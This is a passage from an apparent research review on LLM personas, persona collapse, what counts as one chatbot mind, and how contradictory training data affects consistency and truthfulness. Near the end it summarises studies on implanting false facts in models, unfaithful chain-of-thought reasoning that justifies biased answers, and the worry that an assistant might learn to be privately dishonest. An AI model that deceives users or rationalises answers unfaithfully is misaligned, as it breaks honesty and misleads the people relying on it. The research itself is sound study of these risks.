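where p_c is the share of personas that chose option c. E is 1 if every persona chooses the same option and 5 if they use all five options equally. Qwen3 4B averaged 1.20. A model trained for role play, CoSER-Llama-8B, averaged 4.27, but this isn't necessarily a sign of distinct worldviews, because random answers would also score highly.

### One model's voice in many personas

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, compared the influence of the persona with that of the model by having five open models from different companies play the same personas in a simulated social network. They took the personas from Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and rotated the models between personas. Each role instruction contained a display name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts.

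They then trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences in 145,090 posts and comments. One classifier identified which of 43 personas had written a text with 32.6% accuracy, compared with 2.3% for guessing. Another identified which of five models had written it with 92% accuracy. Its accuracy was still 90% for personas missing from its training data, so it had learned habits that each model carries into new roles. For instance, GLM-4 often wrote "resonates deeply", and gpt-oss often mentioned an "audit trail".

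The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because picking one of five models is easier than picking one of 43 personas. The persona classifier was right 14 times as often as guessing would be, compared with less than five times for the model classifier, so the personas differ in recognizable ways.

Another test compared the influence of model and persona more directly by averaging the text features for each combination of the two, then finding the most similar other combination. In 92% of cases, this was the same model playing a different persona. Random matching would also pick the same model more often than the same persona, because more combinations share a model. But if all five models had played all 43 personas, it would have picked the same model only about 20% of the time.

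A model's personas therefore share a recognizable voice. The experiment doesn't show that they share opinions, because the text features mix topics with style. The personas may also have been unusually alike, since they all came from a network for AI agents.

The model also affected how other agents responded. In networks with four models, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, while the persona explained 5.6%. In the medical simulation, the persona mattered more. When Bai and colleagues replaced the model that played the chair and deputy on ten of the cases, the rate of immediate surgery shifted by 3 to 20 percentage points for each persona, less than the autocratic and avoidant personas had shifted it. A role instruction about how to make decisions can strongly affect them, but when the persona is a short biography, much of the writing still depends on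 the model's habits.

In *The Pragmatic Persona* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), one model interviewed another for three to five turns and guessed its hidden persona. The interviewer looked for unstated links between ideas, such as a knife being the instrument of a murder, and built a graph of them. The researchers report that this method identified personas more consistently than methods based on word frequency or style. A persona may therefore affect how a model connects ideas as well as which words it uses.

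### Sameness and caricature

If a model relies on a few prominent attributes and ignores the rest, personas that share those attributes become nearly identical, while the differences between groups become exaggerated. Xiao and colleagues call the loss of variety across a simulated population "persona collapse."

To measure it, they compared the models' questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States. Their coverage score is the share of these people whose answers are close to those of at least one simulated persona. The cutoff for "close" varies by person and depends on how near the most similar other people's answers are. They also estimated how many independent ways the answers vary around each set of answers. This estimate was 14.4 for the human answers and between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the eight models.

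Qwen3 4B covered the most people, 80%, but had only about half as much independent variation as people do. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model designed for role play, had more independent variation than people do but covered only 6% of them, so its variety was mostly unlike human variety. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely narrowed the gap. The study didn't include any leading proprietary models.

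CoSER-Llama-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on literary characters. This training reduced coverage from 47% to 16%, and 84% of the resulting model's questionnaire answers were the middle option.

The personas also often left out parts of their social identity. Across the models, they mentioned their gender in 89% of self-introductions and their country in 86%, but their age in only 30% and their social class in 23%. A population of these personas would look diverse in gender and nationality but rarely mention class. People often leave their class out of an introduction too, so the omission alone doesn't prove that class had no effect on the models' responses.

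Adding detail to a persona may make collapse worse. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that more complex personas consistently reduced the diversity of behavior. In one Qwen model with 72 billion weights, the loss grew from about 35% before post-training to 59% after it. Rewording the prompts hardly changed the distances between personas. The reduced diversity seems to conflict with the earlier finding that detailed, realistic profiles make characters easier to tell apart. However, the two studies measured variety in different ways, and adding attributes to a profile isn't the same as making it more realistic.

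Model replies are also alike in chats without a role instruction. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, compared human and model replies to 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit. They call the approach of a single reply its "persona" and distinguish five. A reply can constructively comfort people, constructively challenge them, give neutral practical help, comfort them without helping them face the situation, or be harshly cynical.

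GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave constructive comfort in 91.3% to 99.8% of their replies, compared with 46.2% for people. The effective number of approaches, which would be 5 if all five were equally common, was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. A language model classified the replies, and using a different one changed the size of the gap between people and models but not its direction.

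Post-training seems to cause much of this narrowing. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model, constructive comfort rose from 26.9% of replies in the base model to 74.0% in the finished assistant. When the researchers trained the finished assistant to imitate human replies, its replies became about as varied as people's, but the advice got worse. When the human reply was a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the imitations were cynical. Experienced advice-givers preferred the imitations to the original assistant's replies only about a quarter of the time.

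The model can also do more than its default style shows. Olmo made six attempts at each situation that called for a constructive challenge, and at least one attempt offered a challenge in only 7.9% of these situations. This rate roughly tripled when Olmo received a description of the human reply's approach, without the reply itself.

### What counts as one character

If the same voice runs through all of a model's personas, it's unclear whether someone who talks to several of them has met several characters or only one. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that a lasting character in a chatbot conversation is an illusion. Different data centers may process successive replies, and he thinks the written record of the conversation connects those replies too weakly to make them the work of one mind.

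Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, disagree with Birch about where the character is. They locate it in the exchange between the user and the model, so it doesn't matter which machine writes each reply. Their argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the best way to predict its behavior. To be the best, a way of predicting must be accurate and practical, and it shouldn't assume more minds than necessary.

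They first apply this test to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her desire for order at court, or equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her idea of the queen. The second explanation needs two minds instead of four and also covers the moments when a player steps out of character, so by this test the queen has no mind of her own.

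A chatbot character would fail in the same way if the language model had a mind and were playing the character. Keeling and Street think it doesn't, partly because post-trained models show no coherent psychology outside the chat format. They also reject the idea that the user imagines the character, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* imagines Wilson, the volleyball he befriends. Two people who disagree about how a chatbot character will respond can check by asking it, but they would have no way to check their guesses about Wilson's mood. Keeling and Street conclude that the character plausibly has a mind, but they leave open whether it is conscious.

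Keeling and Street's objection to the queen could also apply to chatbot characters. If a model's habits and the text of the prompt predict its replies as well as the character's supposed beliefs and desires do, we don't need to suppose that the character has a mind. Keeling and Street accept that this may be true of a model told only "You are a pirate". The agreeable personas suggest that it could also be true of richer characters, because they were no more likely to go along with users. The autocratic chair supports Keeling and Street's view better, because its described traits did help predict its decisions. Their argument also depends on Dennett's account of minds, which they adopt without defending.

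Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, look for continuity inside the network. They point out that attention passes far more information from one token to the next than the written words contain. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for the word "rabbit" was active before the line began, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

The researchers also took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious and edited the model's stored activations without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten attempts without the edit and a "language model" in all ten with it. Its persona therefore depended partly on activations stored from its earlier replies, though they describe the experiment as preliminary.

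Beckmann and Butlin consider three answers to the question of what would count as one mind, if language models have minds at all.

| View | What counts as one mind | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual instance | One model's activity in one conversation | Its values can change completely partway through |
| Instance-persona | The part of that activity in which one persona is active | A new mind would start with the old one's memories |
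| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one persona, in every conversation | No memories or intentions connect the conversations |

On the virtual instance view, a sudden change of persona is like the case of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People said he was no longer Gage, but we still usually count him as one person. Supporters of the instance-persona view can reply that his continuing body matters to this judgment, and that a language model has nothing equivalent. The objection about memories is harder to answer, because the connections that Beckmann and Butlin use against Birch also persist through a change of persona.

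On the model-persona view, a user who loses an account, starts again with the same model and brings back the persona they knew has found the same character again, which seems natural. But the view also implies that one mind could believe opposite things in two simultaneous conversations. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The view also requires personas to have natural boundaries inside the network, and Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the evidence for such boundaries is only partial.

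The two papers differ on what happens when a conversation switches to another model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin think the switch probably brings in a new mind, because the new model has to rebuild every internal state from the transcript and may form different plans. Keeling and Street think the character can survive if the new model is similar enough to continue its behavior, just as several men in turn become the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*.

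That condition may be hard to meet when the models come from different companies. In Roytburg and Ippolito's experiment, a persona's writing usually resembled the same model's other personas more than it resembled the same persona played by another model. But the experiment measured only wording, and a character might keep its beliefs and values even if its wording changed.

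## Whether contradictory training data makes a model contradict itself

A model's output will reflect some of the disagreement among the people who wrote its training text, but how depends on whether each writer is consistent and whether the context reveals who is speaking.

A model can contradict itself in three ways. It may answer a question differently in two conversations because the earlier text differs. It may answer differently on two tries with the same context. Or it may assert something and then deny it in the same reply.

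Contradictory training data should make a model's answers differ between contexts, because conservative and progressive columnists write different things and a good predictor has to reproduce both. Answers should also differ between samples from the same context when that context doesn't establish who is writing. Contradictions within a reply should only be about as common as they are in individual authors' work, because the start of a reply is evidence about who is writing the rest.

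### A claim that 30% of authors deny

Suppose 70% of authors assert a claim, 30% deny it, and no author ever wavers. If the context contains a source cue, such as the name of a newspaper that always asserts the claim, an ideal predictor follows the source. Without a cue, it asserts the claim with a probability of 70%. Two independent samples disagree when one asserts the claim and the other denies it, which has a probability of

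2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

The model therefore contradicts itself on 42% of such pairs even though it has learned the data perfectly. With greedy decoding, it always asserts the claim, so the minority view never appears in the output, although the model still assigns it a probability of 30%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 lowers the minority view's share to about 16% and the rate of disagreement to 26%.

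When someone repeats a question in the same conversation, the second answer agrees with the first, because the first answer is now in the context and rules out authors who hold the opposite view. The same model would therefore look consistent within one chat but unreliable across separate chats.

Real authors do waver. The table shows what an ideal predictor would do if authors were less consistent.

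| How authors behave | Two separate samples disagree | Two statements in one reply disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Each author keeps to one view | 42% | 0% |
| Each author departs from their own view 10% of the time | 45% | 18% |
| Every author asserts the claim 70% of the time, at random | 42% | 42% |

The same share of statements in the training data assert the claim in the top and bottom rows. We therefore can't predict how often a model will contradict itself within a reply just by counting contradictory statements in its training data. We also need to know whether each author's statements agree with each other.

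Wrong answers also tend to differ from one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes experiments on networks with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion weights, trained on math problems that each appear with a correct and an incorrect solution. The paper criticizes the usual test, which compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. If errors can take N forms, a model that reproduces the training frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N, so it passes the test without any preference for truth. The paper therefore also compares the correct answer with all the wrong ones together.

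The same arithmetic affects greedy decoding. If 40% of authors give the right answer and the other 60% split evenly among six wrong ones, greedy decoding gives the right answer every time, though most authors are wrong and two random samples would disagree 78% of the time. A popular myth doesn't split this way, because everyone who believes it gives the same wrong answer. The splitting of wrong answers may be part of why models trained on contradictory text often prefer correct ones, but the paper doesn't settle the question. By its own account, both of its attempts to establish a mechanism turned out to measure something else.

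### Whether false statements occur together

A model can separate reliable from unreliable text more easily if false statements cluster in the same texts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for such clusters in 2,913 news articles, using existing labels for whether each event certainly happened or certainly didn't. About 2.1% of the labeled mentions were of events that didn't happen, and two mentions from the same article both fell into this group about twice as often as chance would predict. The researchers treat this as evidence that false assertions cluster. The evidence is weak, though, because the labels record how a text presents an event, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as "false".

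Their experiments on artificial text are more informative. Each example contained two pairs of a subject and an attribute, comparable to "the capital of France, Paris" and "Churchill's nationality, British". In 99% of the examples, both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A network that notices a wrong attribute in the first pair can therefore predict that the second attribute will be random as well. With a large number of possible attributes, the average saving from this knowledge is

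H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits per example, where ρ is the share of true examples. The saving is a full bit when half the examples are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are, so mostly accurate text puts little pressure on a network to learn the distinction.

The networks still learned to distinguish true openings from false ones, but late. Within the first 1,000 batches of training, they memorized the correct attributes and predicted them even after a false opening. A linear classifier could not separate the two kinds of opening using the networks' activations until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the networks became less confident in the memorized answer after a false opening. These networks never developed the distinction when all the training examples were true.

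A simplified version of the network shows how this can work. The network compares the attribute in the text with the one it has memorized. If they match, their contributions cancel, leaving small activations. A later step rescales the activations to a standard size, which magnifies what remains and makes the next prediction more confident. If they don't match, the activations are larger, and the same rescaling leaves the next prediction less certain.

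In this setup, "truth" means only the most frequent answer in the training data. If most authors repeated a myth, the network would treat the myth as true and corrections of it as false.

Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, was also sensitive to false context. The probability of a correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Steering the activations towards their average for true sentences tended to raise that probability again, so the correct answer was evidently still available in the model when the false context made it less likely. Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim that large models use the same mechanism as their small ones.

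### Truthful authors as a group

An author who is right about vaccines may never write about economics, so a model needs a way to connect reliable authors across subjects. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that reliable authors share features, such as a formal style, that let a model treat them as one truthful persona.

Researchers tested this with invented arithmetic operators. Each operator had two meanings, and the researchers designated one as true. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it meant addition and 1 if it meant subtraction. Every equation began with a symbol for its author. Truthful authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful authors used it at most 20% of the time.

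In one version of the training data, two authors were truthful about all four operators and a third was untruthful about all of them. In another version, each of these three authors was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The data also included four other authors who used only three of the operators, and the researchers then had the network complete these authors' equations for the fourth.

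Both versions of the training data contained many contradictions, but only one included a consistently truthful group, which gave the network a truthful persona to generalize from. With that version, the network extended each author's habits to the new operator, favoring true answers for an author who had been truthful so far and false answers for one who had been untruthful. With the other version, there was no clear pattern. The network even favored false answers for the most truthful of the four authors, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

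Just before the network wrote an answer, probes of its internal state recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false answer in 79% to 96%, depending on the author. Probes for the answers to an unrelated operation were much less accurate, at 45% to 48% and 24% to 25%. The network apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that matched the author, so it could store contradictory rules without mixing them in its output.

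To test a real model, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open assistant, on either the true or the false answers to TruthfulQA questions. They then tested it on 164 other TruthfulQA questions and on a separate set of misconceptions.

| Fine-tuning | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA | Truthful answers, other misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 59% |
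| False answers | 10% | 31% |

The training questions didn't cover the facts being tested, so the model must have learned something more general. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't help, so the improvement probably didn't come from practice at answering questions. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and a model could improve by saying it more often. On the other misconceptions, the gain from training on true answers was well within the margin of error, while the loss from training on false answers was not. There is thus better evidence that a model can learn to be generally untruthful than that it can learn to be generally truthful.

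The task is easier in the arithmetic experiment than on the web, because each author is labeled with a symbol and truthful authors agree about nearly everything. On the web, experts disagree, and a model usually has to infer who an author is from their writing.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model might also learn to give more weight to new information from a source that has been reliable before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with Pythia 2.8B, an open base model, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about them. Separate training documents linked each alias to a famous person, and each of these definitions began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters.

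Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag always disagreed with them. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, all of them correct. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. It predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions.

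The effect was small but statistically clear, and it grew as the tags predicted reliability more accurately. When a tag was right only half the time, it had no effect. When the tags were 95% reliable, the model relied more on a wrong definition with the trusted tag than on a correct one with the distrusted tag. A model that has learned which sources to trust can therefore accept a false claim even when its other training data contradicts it.

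When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag, which remains unexplained. The effect appeared only when the person's name came at the end of the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found it in several kinds of network, but always with artificial data.

More realistic sources had less influence in *Believe It or Not* (2025), which used synthetic documents to implant false facts in models. Rewriting the documents to mention famous institutions, invented ones or none had no strong effect on how firmly the models adopted the facts, though replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat. Consistency across the documents and direct reinforcement of the false fact mattered more. This doesn't refute the tag experiment, because each rewrite changed the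 whole set of documents. No model was trained on conflicting claims from credible and doubtful sources, and nothing in the documents indicated which institutions were reliable.

The source given for a claim does affect a model's answer when the conflicting claims are in the context. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models clearly prefer information from sources with a reputation for credibility. But a model's stated source preferences differ significantly from the sources it actually follows, so they don't reliably show which sources will influence its answers.

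### Source labels in pre-training

A web page's address already labels its source. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a simplified version of this label on networks trained on invented biographies. One-eighth of the training text repeated a limited set of useful biographies. The rest was junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. They measured how many bits of the useful biographies a network stored per weight.

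With 100 exposures to each useful biography, the junk reduced this capacity by up to a factor of 20. Adding the same special token to the start of every useful document cut the loss to a factor of 2, and with 300 exposures the loss disappeared. The network had to learn from the training text alone that documents with this token were worth remembering.

The junk didn't contradict the useful biographies because it was about different people, so the experiment shows that a label can help a network select what to store, but not that it can help resolve contradictions. When the junk repeatedly covered only 1,000 people, it did no harm, even without a label.

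In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web text, putting each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and leaving it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 across ten tests. A standard model averaged 55.7 with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7. Replacing the domain names with random codes also worked, which suggests that the labels help mainly by grouping pages from the same source.

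After training, the same model also gave better or worse answers depending on the source suggested by a domain name in the prompt, much as in the Professor Smith test. On a test of common-sense knowledge, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia website's domain name and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Without a domain name, it scored 54.7%.

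The final stage without labels was essential. A model trained only on text with addresses scored 28.8% on a set of difficult science questions when the prompt had no address, compared with 42.7% for a standard model. Labels can help a model distinguish its sources, but the model may come to depend on them. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, and most of their tests measure general ability, so the one-point average gain is weak evidence about contradictions.

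### Conflicts without a usable label

Often nothing in the text shows which of two conflicting claims to follow. When contradictory training data leaves conflicting information in a model's weights, researchers call it an intra-memory conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) creates such a conflict by further training a model on pairs of biographies that are identical except for one detail, such as the person's university. The prompt then asks for that detail without indicating which biography to use. An ideal predictor would divide its probability between the two universities according to how often each appeared in training.

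*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) discusses semantic entropy, a measure of such conflicts. Researchers sample several answers from the model, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. The entropy is 0 if all the answers agree, 0.88 bits if they split 70/30 between two meanings, and 1 bit if they split evenly.

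A high value doesn't necessarily mean that sources disagree. If a model names two different prime ministers, both may be correct for different years. Adding a date to the question would remove that conflict, but it wouldn't settle a real dispute about history. The paper considers both changing and disputed facts and concludes that the field needs new measures of conflicts inside a model's memory.

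Developers can also train a model to treat whatever appears inside a special tag as true, including false claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model accepted 9% of the false facts in a test before this training, 65% after training on 100 other facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. An internal measure of whether the model treats a statement as false gave about the same result for tagged falsehoods as for falsehoods that another model had learned in training.

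The tag therefore let the same weights treat a statement as true in one context and false in another. But the separation was incomplete, since false statements in the system prompt without the tag also registered as less false than in the original model.

### Models without an assigned persona

Most people talk to a model's default Assistant, so its consistency matters. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to GPT-4o and several open models. They compared answers across paraphrases of a question, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into four languages.

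The models were relatively consistent on all four measures, but less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. We would expect this if disagreement among authors caused part of the inconsistency. Base models don't fit this explanation as well, because they were more consistent than fine-tuned models and about equally consistent on every topic, even though they are closest to the contradictory training text.

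How researchers measure consistency may explain some of this. A base model that gives "yes" a 70% probability for every paraphrase of a question is perfectly consistent if we compare probabilities, but two sampled answers would still disagree 42% of the time. Alternatively, fine-tuning may add conflicts of its own. Moore and colleagues found that the consistency of fine-tuned models varied by topic in a similar way to that of their 165 human participants, so this variation isn't necessarily a defect.

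These models are now old. In the more recent tests by Filbry and colleagues, related probability estimates conflicted far more often across separate chats than within one chat, as the 70/30 example predicts.

### Answering no to both questions

Some contradictions have little to do with disagreement among authors. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) gave 15 leading models of the time pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the things compared. One might ask whether river A is longer than river B, and the other whether B is longer than A. Unless the rivers are equally long, exactly one answer should be yes. Models sometimes answered no to both and wrote reasoning to support each answer.

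Uncertainty about the facts would make double noes and double yeses equally common. For example, a model might give a 70% probability that A is longer because its sources disagree. If it answers yes to "Is A longer?" 70% of the time and to "Is B longer?" 30% of the time, then in separate chats it will say no to both 21% of the time and yes to both 21% of the time. If it also has a habit of saying no, which lowers the log odds of yes by 2 on both questions, it will say no to both 72% of the time and yes to both only about 1% of the time. A large imbalance between double noes and double yeses therefore suggests a bias in answering.

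Arcuschin and colleagues considered whether the models might be recalling different facts on each try. They found several pieces of evidence against this and concluded that models often have a bias tied to the form of the question, then produce reasoning that justifies the biased answer.

Contradictory training data may still contribute indirectly. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer, was more likely when the model's initial belief was weak. A given shift in log odds changes a probability most when it is near 50%, so if conflicting sources leave an answer's probability near 50%, even a modest bias can decide the answer.

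### Claude and "3 + 5 = 8"

Conflicting sources are a poor explanation for a mistake that Marks and colleagues describe. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that the equation was correct, but it began its reply with "No" and called the equation incorrect. It then said the equation was correct after all and apologized for the confusion.

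Hardly anyone denies that 3 + 5 = 8, and people writing online seldom contradict themselves about a simple sum. Marks and colleagues attribute the model's mistake about this sum to a strong bias towards answering no to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. Their best guess is that the bias comes from conflicting expectations about the Assistant. The model may expect the Assistant to be knowledgeable and helpful, but also to say no to such questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare the model to an actor who gets inconsistent stage directions and can't turn them into a believable character.

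A simpler explanation is that post-training taught the model to begin certain answers with "No", without any expectation about a character. Once "No" is in the context, the most natural continuation is to say that the equation is wrong. As the reply repeats the equation, the model's knowledge of arithmetic outweighs the first word, and the reply changes to saying the equation is correct. This explains the order of events just as well.

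Marks and colleagues suggest more generally that strange mistakes may reflect a model's limited abilities. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know the right temperature. But a lack of knowledge can't explain the arithmetic case, because the model had just given the right answer in its reasoning. If limited ability caused the mistake, the model must have failed to carry that answer into its reply.

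A single transcript is consistent with both explanations, but an experiment could help separate them by having the model write an answer for someone else, such as a math teacher in a story. The bias should weaken if it comes from expectations about the Assistant, and remain if it comes from a habit tied to the form of the question.

### When views separate and when they mix

These experiments suggest when a model can learn distinct personas from contradictory data. The conflicting authors need to differ in some way that the context reveals, such as a name, a style or an earlier opinion, and each author's views need to be fairly stable. For a persona to extend to new subjects, as in the arithmetic experiment, groups of authors must be right or wrong about many of the same things. The model also needs enough training, because it may learn a distinction late or not at all if that distinction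 rarely improves its predictions.

If the training data contains two common versions of an isolated fact and the prompt gives no cue about the source, we should expect the model to give different answers on different tries. If individual authors also contradict themselves, a model that predicts their text well will sometimes contradict itself within a single reply.

Two newspapers can disagree without confusing a model that knows which one it is reading. Contradictory examples about the Assistant are different because they all share one strong source cue, the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If 70% of post-training examples show the Assistant granting a certain kind of request and 30% show it refusing, the model can't tell from the marker which behavior to expect.

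The model may then learn another cue that separates the examples, such as the topic or the user's wording. The Assistant would behave consistently within each kind of request, but a trivial rewording might change its behavior. Inoculation prompting deliberately provides such a cue. If the model learns no cue, it may reproduce the mixture, as Tan and colleagues' model did with Spanish and French.

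The model may also infer a character who would behave in both ways. Marks and colleagues worry that this could happen when an assistant is trained to deny that it has emotions or moral status. If the rest of its training suggests a humanlike character, the model might infer that the Assistant privately believes otherwise and is lying. This would remove the contradiction but make the Assistant dishonest.

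*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) examines a related conflict, between an assistant's answers and what the model already believes. It compares training on answers that plainly state false outcomes with training on a control set that states true ones, and argues that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment. The character explanation would predict this, because someone who knows the truth and calmly says the opposite is probably willing to deceive in other ways. The model can attribute a false claim on the web to an author who may sincerely believe it, but a false claim in the assistant's turn is evidence about the Assistant.
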